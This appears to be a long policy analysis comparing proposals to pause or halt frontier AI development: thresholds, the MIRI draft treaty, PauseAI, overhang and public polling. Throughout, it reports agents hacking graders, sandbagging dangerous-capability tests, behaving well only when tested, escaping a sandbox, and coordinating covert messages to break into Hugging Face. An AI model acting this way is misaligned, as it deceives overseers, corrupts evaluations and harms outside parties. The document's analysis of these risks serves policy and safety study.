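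A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result on a monitoring test is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. This would be a particular problem for OpenAI's first threshold, which depends on whether people can monitor a model. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Evaluators can check for this by training the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, but the lack of a jump does not prove that it has no hidden ability. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that was grading them in the Hugging Face incident, so evaluators also have to protect the score from tampering.

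Perplexity is less exposed to this problem. Testers measure it on the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning trains it to complete tasks and earn rewards. They check the probability the model gives to each token, so the model has no task to refuse or grader to attack. A company can still manipulate the figure, but the model has much less opportunity to do so.

Kaplan's third measurement, the effect of AI on research, is the closest to what Amodei fears and probably the hardest to turn into a limit. METR examined this effect at Anthropic with unusually deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its general conclusions about risk. It also reported that much of the redacted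 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some of the company's own figures on how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Publishing these figures makes outside scrutiny easier. To use one of them as a limit, governments or companies would have to agree on a level at which research must stop, and on an evaluator with enough access to tell when a company had reached it.

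Combining several measures would be safer than relying on any one of them. Perplexity would give early warning, tests after post-training would catch gains from reinforcement learning, and evaluators inside the company could look for cheating on both. But companies would then have to pass several tests run by outsiders, and the single number that made Pachocki's proposal attractive would be only one part of the rule.

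### Whether voluntary limits last

All the limits that companies adopted in 2026 were voluntary, and Anthropic's history gives reason to doubt that such limits last. In 2023, the company adopted a policy that committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. It removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. This is only one company's decision, but Anthropic had presented itself as unusually careful, and it could withdraw the promise without anyone's permission.

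Companies have nevertheless stopped work for short periods. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost." Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore quotes Amodei as saying the main purpose was to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. In each case, managers chose to stop for a reason they already accepted, whereas a threshold is supposed to stop a company even when its managers would rather continue.

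Amodei also promises in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The company would make that judgment itself, while competitors were releasing stronger models and its own might be nearly finished.

A shared limit would reduce this pressure, and OpenAI argues for common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. But Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. According to the policy researchers Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

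Until governments act, companies will find it easiest to keep promises that end on a fixed date. Anthropic can keep its 14-day promise without giving up a model or passing a safety test. Under a capability threshold with no expiry date, it could have to hold back its best model for years.

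## What would a halt on all frontier development require?

To stop all frontier development, governments would have to find most of the world's AI chips, supervise researchers and deal with countries that refused to join, though they would not have to agree on a perplexity limit or a test score. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto, and it would have no end date. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

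### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would rarely need this definition because the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to give officials access to its code and training data, use only methods on an official list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting.

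A lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall the downloaded copies, but they could try to limit how much people improve them.

Owners would have to declare any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and governments would have 120 days to find every such cluster, register it and place it in a monitored facility. The threshold is 16 H100s partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But someone with $500,000 of undeclared chips could pass the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. This looks like a real gap, since post-training has produced much of the recent progress in AI.

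The 120-day deadline is also optimistic. Under the timeline in an appendix to the draft, officials would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those with more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find the smallest.

A government that suspected a hidden site in another country could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block a search of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on satellites, spies and informants. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right because the host cannot refuse an inspection, but Scher notes that no country has ever used that right.

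Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centers or seize its chips. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and members could still attack it afterward. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the arrangement to defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

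These measures make sense if a single violation could kill everyone, as the drafters believe. A government that doubts this would, by joining, agree in advance that others may bomb it. The threat of attack is also weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because neither could safely attack the other.

### PauseAI's proposal

The campaign group PauseAI has a shorter plan with a higher compute limit. PauseAI (2024) would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has over a trillion weights, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 itself is over the compute limit. In a later version, PauseAI (2025) replaced the reference to GPT-4 in its headline demand with "the most powerful general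 AI systems".

PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty, whereas MIRI would begin with two governments and let them bring in the rest. Under PauseAI's proposal, an international agency would have to approve both new training runs above a certain size and the release of models. MIRI's draft focuses on training and has no general licensing system for releases. PauseAI makes democratic control a condition for resuming development. It urges individual countries to pause immediately, although, according to its *Theory of Change*, it does not expect any country to do so alone.

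The PauseAI and MIRI proposals differ most on research. PauseAI treats limits on publishing new algorithms and on improving hardware as long-term policies, for a time when people might be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars. MIRI would restrict research from the start.

### Why advocates would restrict research

Advocates of a frontier halt think partial limits fail because developers move their effort to whatever remains legal. Tan, a critic of PauseAI's plan, points out that a ban on training would not limit the computing power used to run finished models. Better algorithms are a larger problem for the MIRI draft because they would make undeclared clusters more capable each year.

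A cluster of 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, then after three years the same cluster could do in a year what would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods, more than three times the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. If they improved tenfold a year, the figure would be 5 × 10²⁶, more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Even the lower figure would be a problem for a treaty meant to last decades.

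Progress can also jump suddenly, which averages hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

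The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, as long as the work did not advance AI's general abilities.

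That boundary would be hard to draw. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on machine translation, which an official might well have classed as harmless. The draft lets officials redraw the boundary as they learn more, but by then a useful method may already be public.

### Large training runs, small experiments and secret projects

A broad rule seems in most respects easier to police at declared data centers, because any large unauthorized training run is a violation, whatever the model can do. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from running existing models. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips, so slower cables could prevent a data center from training a large model while still letting it serve customers. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require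 the owner to switch them off.

Policing research is much harder. Scher reports that, according to an earlier study by Barnett, developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could own more than twice that much without declaring it, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

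But many methods that work well in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers who wanted to check would need bigger clusters, which are easier to find. Inspectors could also check the code on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still make discoveries, but it would have trouble using them in the largest data centers.

A legal ban on frontier research would deter many people even without inspections. Scher guesses that if governments made such research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress is proportional to effort and algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, a tenfold improvement would take about 21 years at a tenth of the effort, compared with two years now. A ban could therefore be worth having even if it missed a good deal of research.

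This calculation may be too optimistic, because the researchers who carried on could choose the most promising ideas and use AI to replace absent colleagues. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, although Scher points out that monitoring AI closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. A government could hide chips at a military site, protect the staff from prosecution and give them far more computing power than a rogue academic could buy. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A cluster of 1,000 could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. The drafters think officials could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. Barnett adds that governments might stockpile chips if they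 expected a ban.

Whistleblowers and ordinary espionage would probably be the best ways to uncover such a project. Scher proposes paying whistleblowers on the model of an American program for reporting financial crime, which offers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. It would be harder to recruit whistleblowers in a country where informers risk execution. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research, and a determined government could probably evade them for some time.

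### What people could still do with existing models

| Proposal | Using existing models | Improving them | Building narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Allowed, with monitoring of large clusters | Up to 10²³ FLOP of further training | Encouraged, with possible exemptions from the training limits |
| PauseAI | Release requires a check for dangerous abilities | Only up to GPT-4's level, unless developers can guarantee safety | Allowed |
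| Sanders and Casar | Allowed unless a model meets the definition of superintelligence | Paused for advanced models until a regulator has set rules | Outside the pause if training stays below 10²⁵ FLOP |

Under the MIRI draft, hospitals could keep their diagnostic software, programmers could keep using AI assistants, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling access to their existing models. This would remove much of the immediate burden on the public, and Barnett also recommends leaving existing models available for that reason.

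But this permission was based on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models did not seem able to speed up work on superintelligence much. A year later, Amodei attributed much faster AI progress mainly to AI's help in building its successors. If that is correct, simply running a leading model could now be a form of restricted research.

Governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters. Governments also could not rely on deleting the model, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody has a way to prove that no copy survives.

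Scher describes two possible restrictions. Software could screen users' requests and models' outputs to block research on stronger AI, or chips could be made to run only models on an approved list. Businesses might notice little difference under either restriction, but users could disguise research as ordinary programming, and neither restriction would work on undeclared chips. The longer governments wait to begin a halt, the more likely they are to need such restrictions.

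### The cost of stopping

Barnett points out that companies are building data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving. The MIRI draft would let them keep their chips and earn money from existing models, but they would lose the income they expected from better ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would hurt industry and financial markets. If the American government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. A halt is likely to become politically harder as more businesses come to depend on AI and the companies have more money for lobbying.

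A halt would also delay discoveries. The exemption for narrow systems would protect some medical and scientific work, but general-purpose models have also begun to produce important results, including the mathematics that OpenAI associates with its better pretrained models. A specialized drug-discovery program might not replace a general model that could work across several fields. Nobody can say how large this loss would be, because it depends on models that do not exist yet.

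Armed forces have a different objection. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and it and China would each have to reassure a rival about classified data centers. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This might satisfy generals but make other members suspect that countries were using the exemptions to hide something. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

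The limits on research would restrict speech as well as experiments. Members of the MIRI treaty could not let anyone publish, teach or fund prohibited work. American law already treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

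AI research is also far more open than bomb design. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and many of them publish code that anyone can use. Scher warns that governments could use monitoring of researchers for political repression. The drafters reply that superintelligence could give as few as one to ten people unrivaled power. This is a good reason to accept some surveillance if superintelligence is near, but a weak one if it is a distant possibility.

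### Castro's objection and the replies

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked the Sanders-Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In a statement, ITIF (2026), he argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He considers many of the worst dangers speculative and wants safety work to continue alongside the development of stronger systems. He also argues that China would keep developing AI, so an American ban would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" without removing the danger.

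On China, the sponsors answer that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But the domestic pause would begin before any agreement had been negotiated, so Castro's objection has force until then. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which would bind China from the start, though Castro could still reply that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat.

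Sanders answers the charge of speculation by citing the companies' own leaders. He told reporters at the announcement covered by Axios that these leaders acknowledge they are losing control of the technology. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. However, the 10% figure comes from expert opinion, and no record of past disasters can confirm it. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million could accept this reasoning and still side with Castro.

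PauseAI partly agrees with Castro that researchers need to work on real systems, and it would let an authority approve certain training runs so that safety research could continue. The MIRI researchers doubt that safety work can keep up with companies that are free to build stronger models, and Barnett adds that governments may be unable to undo the damage if safety work falls behind. A later government could lift a halt that proved unnecessary, but most of the benefits would then arrive late, and new medicines could come too late for some patients.

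## Which dangers would remain if each halt were kept?

Even if governments adopted one of the four halts and nobody knowingly broke it, people could still do harm with whatever it left legal, and a developer could still break it by mistake.

Four dangers could remain. Criminals and governments can misuse existing models, for example to break into computer systems. Companies can lose control of AI agents that fall well short of superintelligence. AI systems can speed up AI research so much that a laboratory reaches superintelligence before anyone realizes. AI that works as intended can still put many people out of work or give a few companies and governments too much power.

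*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of keeping a model in use, which adds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops the move to stronger models while it lasts, but the models people already have remain dangerous.

The ratings below are judgments about how much of each danger would remain, compared with no halt. They are based on a capability pause with its threshold set at today's best models and a superintelligence ban with no extra rules on precursors.

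| Halt | Misuse of existing models | Loss of control below superintelligence | Fast self-improvement | Concentrated power and economic disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | High: existing models stay in use and stronger ones join them | High: companies may build more capable agents right up to the line | Medium: automated research stays legal, so a laboratory could cross the line by accident | High: AI could still replace most workers, though nobody could own a superintelligence |
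| Compute cap | High: existing models stay in use, and better algorithms make small ones more dangerous | Medium, then rising: the cap blocks the largest runs, but agents improve beneath it | Medium: AI can search for better algorithms without any run above the cap | High: companies can keep improving models and automating jobs |
| Capability pause | Medium: attackers get no stronger models, but today's become cheaper | Medium: today's agents can already escape | Low: a stronger successor would be illegal, though tests might miss one | Medium: companies can still adapt today's models to new jobs |
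| Frontier halt | Medium: attackers keep the models they have | Medium: the same agents stay in use, but fewer people look for ways to make them stronger | Lowest: the research itself is illegal | Medium: businesses can still adopt today's AI, and its owners may keep their lead |

### Attacks with models that already exist

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on November 24, 2026, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. They did not need a new model to be trained, so even a frontier halt would leave them with everything they were using.

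The NCSC also said the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. So ordinary security work would probably reduce this danger more cheaply than any halt.

A halt might do more about future attacks. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC warned that the "unrelenting progress of frontier AI models" had changed the risk for every organization. If attacks become more dangerous as models improve, a capability pause or frontier halt would prevent some of the worst ones. A superintelligence ban would not, because a model can be excellent at hacking and still fall far short of superintelligence.

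Stopping stronger models would also deny them to defenders. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough. If he is right, a short halt would give defenders time to fix their systems, but a long one could do harm if the next generation of models would have shifted the advantage to defenders.

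### The July incident

The hacking of Hugging Face shows what agents below superintelligence can already do without human direction. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traces the problem to training runs in May and June, in which agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how extensive it was and let testing resume.

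The agents then took a very hard hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Agents searched for the answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

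Many of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the later attacks gained them nothing.

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The company calls the incident a "warning shot." The safeguards were weaker than those OpenAI uses for public products, so the incident is better evidence of what such agents may try than of how often they would succeed in ordinary use. METR has documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

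The main cause of the incident was an internal OpenAI research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models. A ban only on superintelligence would probably have allowed OpenAI to train and test the model and build a stronger one. A capability pause would have prevented the incident only if its threshold had been below the model's capability level.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A frontier halt that only forbade anyone to surpass the best existing model would let them catch up. MIRI's draft treaty would make catching up much harder because it bans every new training run above a low limit.

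### Self-improvement near the line

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and that the length of tasks its models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes the company's warning that rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors." A model with a small flaw could build a successor with a worse one, and people would understand each generation less well than the last.

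Under a superintelligence ban, a company could let AI systems do AI research as long as it stopped before they produced superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems do the research, they might produce far superhuman AI within months or a few years. A company that meant to obey the law might find out too late that it had broken it. The MIRI draft is therefore meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, well short of superintelligence.

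Anthropic expects that if research were fully automated, available computing power would determine the pace of progress. A limit on a company's total computing capacity would then slow self-improvement far more than a limit on each training run.

### Jobs and power

A halt might even speed up economic disruption at first. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests enforcing a temporary pause by making AI companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Customers would have more AI to use, possibly at lower prices. A proposal from IFP, a Washington think tank, would move resources from dangerous kinds of automated research to areas such as new applications of AI. Either policy could make AI safer but also lead companies to replace some workers with it sooner.

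Existing AI could change the economy for years without gains in general ability. A commenter on the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* predicts that if general ability stayed at its 2027 level, economic growth would still rise well above 5% a year as people adapted AI to uses such as robotics. This is one person's guess, but it is a reason to doubt that a frontier halt would protect most jobs.

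The halts differ more in their effects on power. Any of them would prevent a government or company from legally owning a superintelligence if its limit held, but none would prevent a government from using today's AI for surveillance or propaganda. The MIRI draft could also protect the companies already ahead, because they could keep selling their best models while newcomers could not legally train equivalents.

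### How the answer depends on where the risk lies

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe without a halt is 10%. If superintelligence accounts for 95% of that risk, a perfectly kept ban on superintelligence leaves a 0.5% chance, so a broader halt could reduce the risk by at most another half a percentage point. If weaker systems account for half the risk, the ban leaves a 5% chance.

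Scher and colleagues make the best case for the first assumption. They accept that weaker AI could contribute to wars, engineered diseases and economic collapse, but think humanity would probably survive these, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals could take power permanently. Many pessimists reason this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, groups 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, under the view that misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity.

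Scher and colleagues are not satisfied with the narrowest ban, and someone who agrees with them need not be either. That ban leaves little danger only if companies reliably stop before the threshold it sets. If self-improvement could carry them past it by accident, a broader halt is worth having even for someone who fears only superintelligence.

Amodei opposes a halt, but he makes the best case for taking weaker systems seriously. He fears that a more capable swarm of AI systems could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a swarm could be much less capable than a superintelligence, because it would need to be good at hacking and hard to remove, but would not need to be better than people at everything.

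In an example from the AI Futures Project, even more of the risk comes before the end. AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Gan models this example and places a quarter of the accumulated danger in the first half of the rise in ability. The chance of surviving the whole period is 0.25, so the chance of surviving the first half of that rise is 0.25^¼, or about 0.71.

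In this example, the chance of a catastrophe before the halt is 29% if development stops halfway, and the full 75% if a superintelligence ban stops it only at the end. These figures are assumed rather than measured, but they show how a ban could be perfectly enforced and still come too late to prevent most of the risk.

Other people think the risk of catastrophe is too small to justify any halt. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that stopping AI would be like halting technology itself, because it would shut off the source of nearly all growth. The 2026 incidents are also consistent with this view. The NCSC says known precautions would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen, and Amodei acknowledges that the July incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. On this view, governments should punish hackers, make companies secure their test systems, and let development continue.

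For people who hold this view, a superintelligence ban would be the least harmful of the four halts, because it would be the last to forbid anything. But anyone who rates the risk so low because of past experience has to explain why that experience is a good guide, since nobody has yet had to control a system much more capable than today's.

### The overhang argument

Some argue that a halt could increase the danger when it ends. Unused discoveries could build up under a perplexity cap, and chips pile up during a pause because factories keep producing them. When governments lift the pause, developers use the accumulated discoveries and chips at once, and AI jumps back toward the level it would have reached without the pause. Society then has less time to adjust to each new model.

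Some halts are much more exposed than others. In the earlier compute cap example, computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At those rates, developers coming out of a three-year capability pause could use about 18 times as much computing power, and each operation would achieve 27 times as much. Their first large training run could match one that would take about 475 times as much computation with today's methods.

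A compute cap would produce a smaller jump because developers would have been using better algorithms all along. Only chips would accumulate, giving an 18-fold increase. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But ideas that work only in very large training runs would go unused under a cap, so the jump could exceed 18-fold.

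A frontier halt can avoid much of the problem if it also restricts research. If algorithms improved at a tenth of the usual rate, three years of progress would make them only 1.4 times as efficient, and the total jump would be at most about 25-fold. Limits on better chips, which the MIRI draft includes, would reduce it further. A superintelligence ban creates no overhang until companies get close to the line. After that, it creates one as a capability pause does, but at a much more dangerous level of ability.

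*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* found no clear example of a similar jump in other technologies. The nearest cases were land speed records, which recovered only partially and briefly, and perhaps the US Navy between the world wars. This is mildly reassuring, but it's hard to find another technology whose main ingredient would have kept growing as quickly during a halt as AI's would.

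Chip supply is another point of dispute. The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* cited the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sudden leap to superintelligence. A commenter replied that the same money would buy far more computing later. If performance rose fourfold with each of three new generations of chips, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause.

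The essay also separates the claim that an overhang might make a pause less useful than it looks from the claim, often confused with it, that an overhang might make a pause worse than no pause at all. If a three-year pause leads to a jump that cancels two years of the delay, researchers have still gained a year. Larsen and colleagues would judge whether the pause was still harmful by weighing the faster progress afterward against the extra time.

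Gan quantifies this comparison using the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario and assuming that safety research achieves nothing. After a 12-month pause at the start, a laboratory has four times as much computing power and does research twice as fast. It therefore spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels of ability, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because a dangerous model stays in use during the pause.

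This result assumes, as Gan's model does, that the danger of moving to a stronger AI system depends on how far ability rises, not how fast. People worried about overhang reject that assumption. If speed makes each step more dangerous, for example because nobody has time to test the new system, catching up after a halt could add risk.

The remaining danger also depends on how much useful safety research is done during the halt. When Gan assumes that a pause moves the freed computing power into safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls by 21 to 68 percentage points across ten versions of the model. The forum post *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that five well-used years with capable models could reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than ten years with development stopped at a low level of ability. A frontier halt that starts early may therefore avoid more immediate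 danger but leave researchers with models from which they learn less.

Governments can also control how a halt ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute could disappear suddenly if it expires, a government repeals it, or developers meet the condition for lifting it. Raising the limit gradually, as Larsen and colleagues suggest, works only if the halt ends as planned. If an international agreement collapses, each side may rush to use its chips before the other does. For that case, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each country could destroy the other's chips.

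## Does public support fall as the proposed halt widens?

Americans support narrow halts slightly more than broad ones, but breadth matters much less than how a pollster asks the question. In the best comparison, support fell by 7 percentage points when the halt also covered weaker systems. In another survey, support for the same ban fell by 42 points when the pollster changed the alternative it was compared with. A campaigner who narrows a proposed halt to please voters may therefore gain very little support and leave more of the danger in place.

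### The same people on two thresholds

The fairest test is to ask the same people the same question about two different halts. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, did this for the Future of Life Institute in a survey of 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The survey described expert-level AI, which would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents rated arguments for and against building each one and said how companies should develop it, if at all.

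A ban on expert-level AI is the broader of the two, because companies would reach its threshold sooner and could not build anything stronger either. These are the results from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the institute's own summary, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

| Position | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
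|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 17% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | 34% | 40% |
| In between ("ambiguous") | 16% | 22% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 16% | 17% |

Support for holding the technology back fell from 64% to 57% when the threshold was lowered to expert-level AI. The whole drop came from fewer people answering "never", while more people wanted to wait for proof of safety. The share in favor of going ahead rose by only one point. A broad halt would probably draw more support if it were temporary.

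Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among the 24% with the highest scores, 72% would hold back superhuman AI and 71% would hold back expert-level AI. The figures were 64% and 58% in the middle group, and 49% and 45% among those who scored lowest. The best-informed people were the most willing to stop development, and their support differed least between the two levels. They may think expert-level AI would soon lead to superhuman AI. But they were older and better educated than average, so knowledge may not be the reason.

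### The same ban against two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of each question. On the narrowest halt, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them," and 8% disagreed.

The survey also tested a much broader ban, on "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence." It would last until research proved stronger systems safe. This is close to a frontier halt, although it would leave research on algorithms legal. Voters had to choose between the ban and one of two alternatives, either no regulation of AI systems at all or guardrails, meaning compulsory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The institute used much the same format to ask about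 a ban on new data centers in the voter's own community.

| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| New local data centers | Data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| New local data centers | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

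The same voters answered every question, so about two-thirds or more of those who preferred the ban on stronger AI to no regulation stopped choosing it when the alternative was guardrails. The data center ban lost only a third of its support. The ban on stronger AI was more popular than the data center ban when the alternative was no regulation, but well behind it when the alternative was guardrails. A pollster could make either ban look more popular by choosing the alternative.

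*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) interprets support for the ban as more a rejection of having no rules than a demand for prohibition. That seems right, but the guardrails in the question were unusually good. Models would have to include protections against extreme risks, including AI "evading human control." Many supporters of a halt want one because they think nobody knows how to build such protections. A voter who assumed the protections would work as described had little reason to want a ban as well.

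Support for the broad ban was 19 points lower than for the statement on smarter-than-human AI, even when the alternative was no regulation. Breadth may explain some of that gap, but the statement had no competing option, which would have made it easier to accept.

The difference between the parties is harder to dismiss. The narrow statement had the support of 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. When they had to choose between the broad ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats chose the ban, compared with 56% of Republicans. The phrase "no regulation" presumably attracted some of the 24% of Republicans who chose that option. Even so, a halt that both parties accept in a narrow form could become a partisan issue as it widens.

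### Superintelligence, the Sanders-Casar bill and data centers

Other surveys covered only one halt, or rules that differ in more than breadth. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on February 19 and 20, 2026, with almost the same wording as the Statement on Superintelligence. Of these voters, 45% strongly agreed with the prohibition, 24% somewhat agreed and 9% disagreed. The rest were unsure.

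The same people were more supportive of a rule against designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, with 76% agreeing. A ban on self-improvement could affect AI companies well before a ban on superintelligence did, so the more popular rule was the one that would restrict companies sooner. The comparison is weak, though, because the question combined four prohibitions, and some people may have agreed mainly because of the one on weapons.

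In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette ran another survey, this time of 1,000 registered voters, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It found that 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Support for a legal ban may have been lower, since some of those voters may not have wanted to make building it a crime.

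The Sanders-Casar bill did better. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports 68% support in a Data for Progress survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. The article appeared on September 10, almost two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so these voters were reacting to a description rather than the final text. The bill combines a narrow ban with a broader pause, so the 68% cannot show which part people liked, or whether some disliked the pause but accepted it for the sake of the ban.

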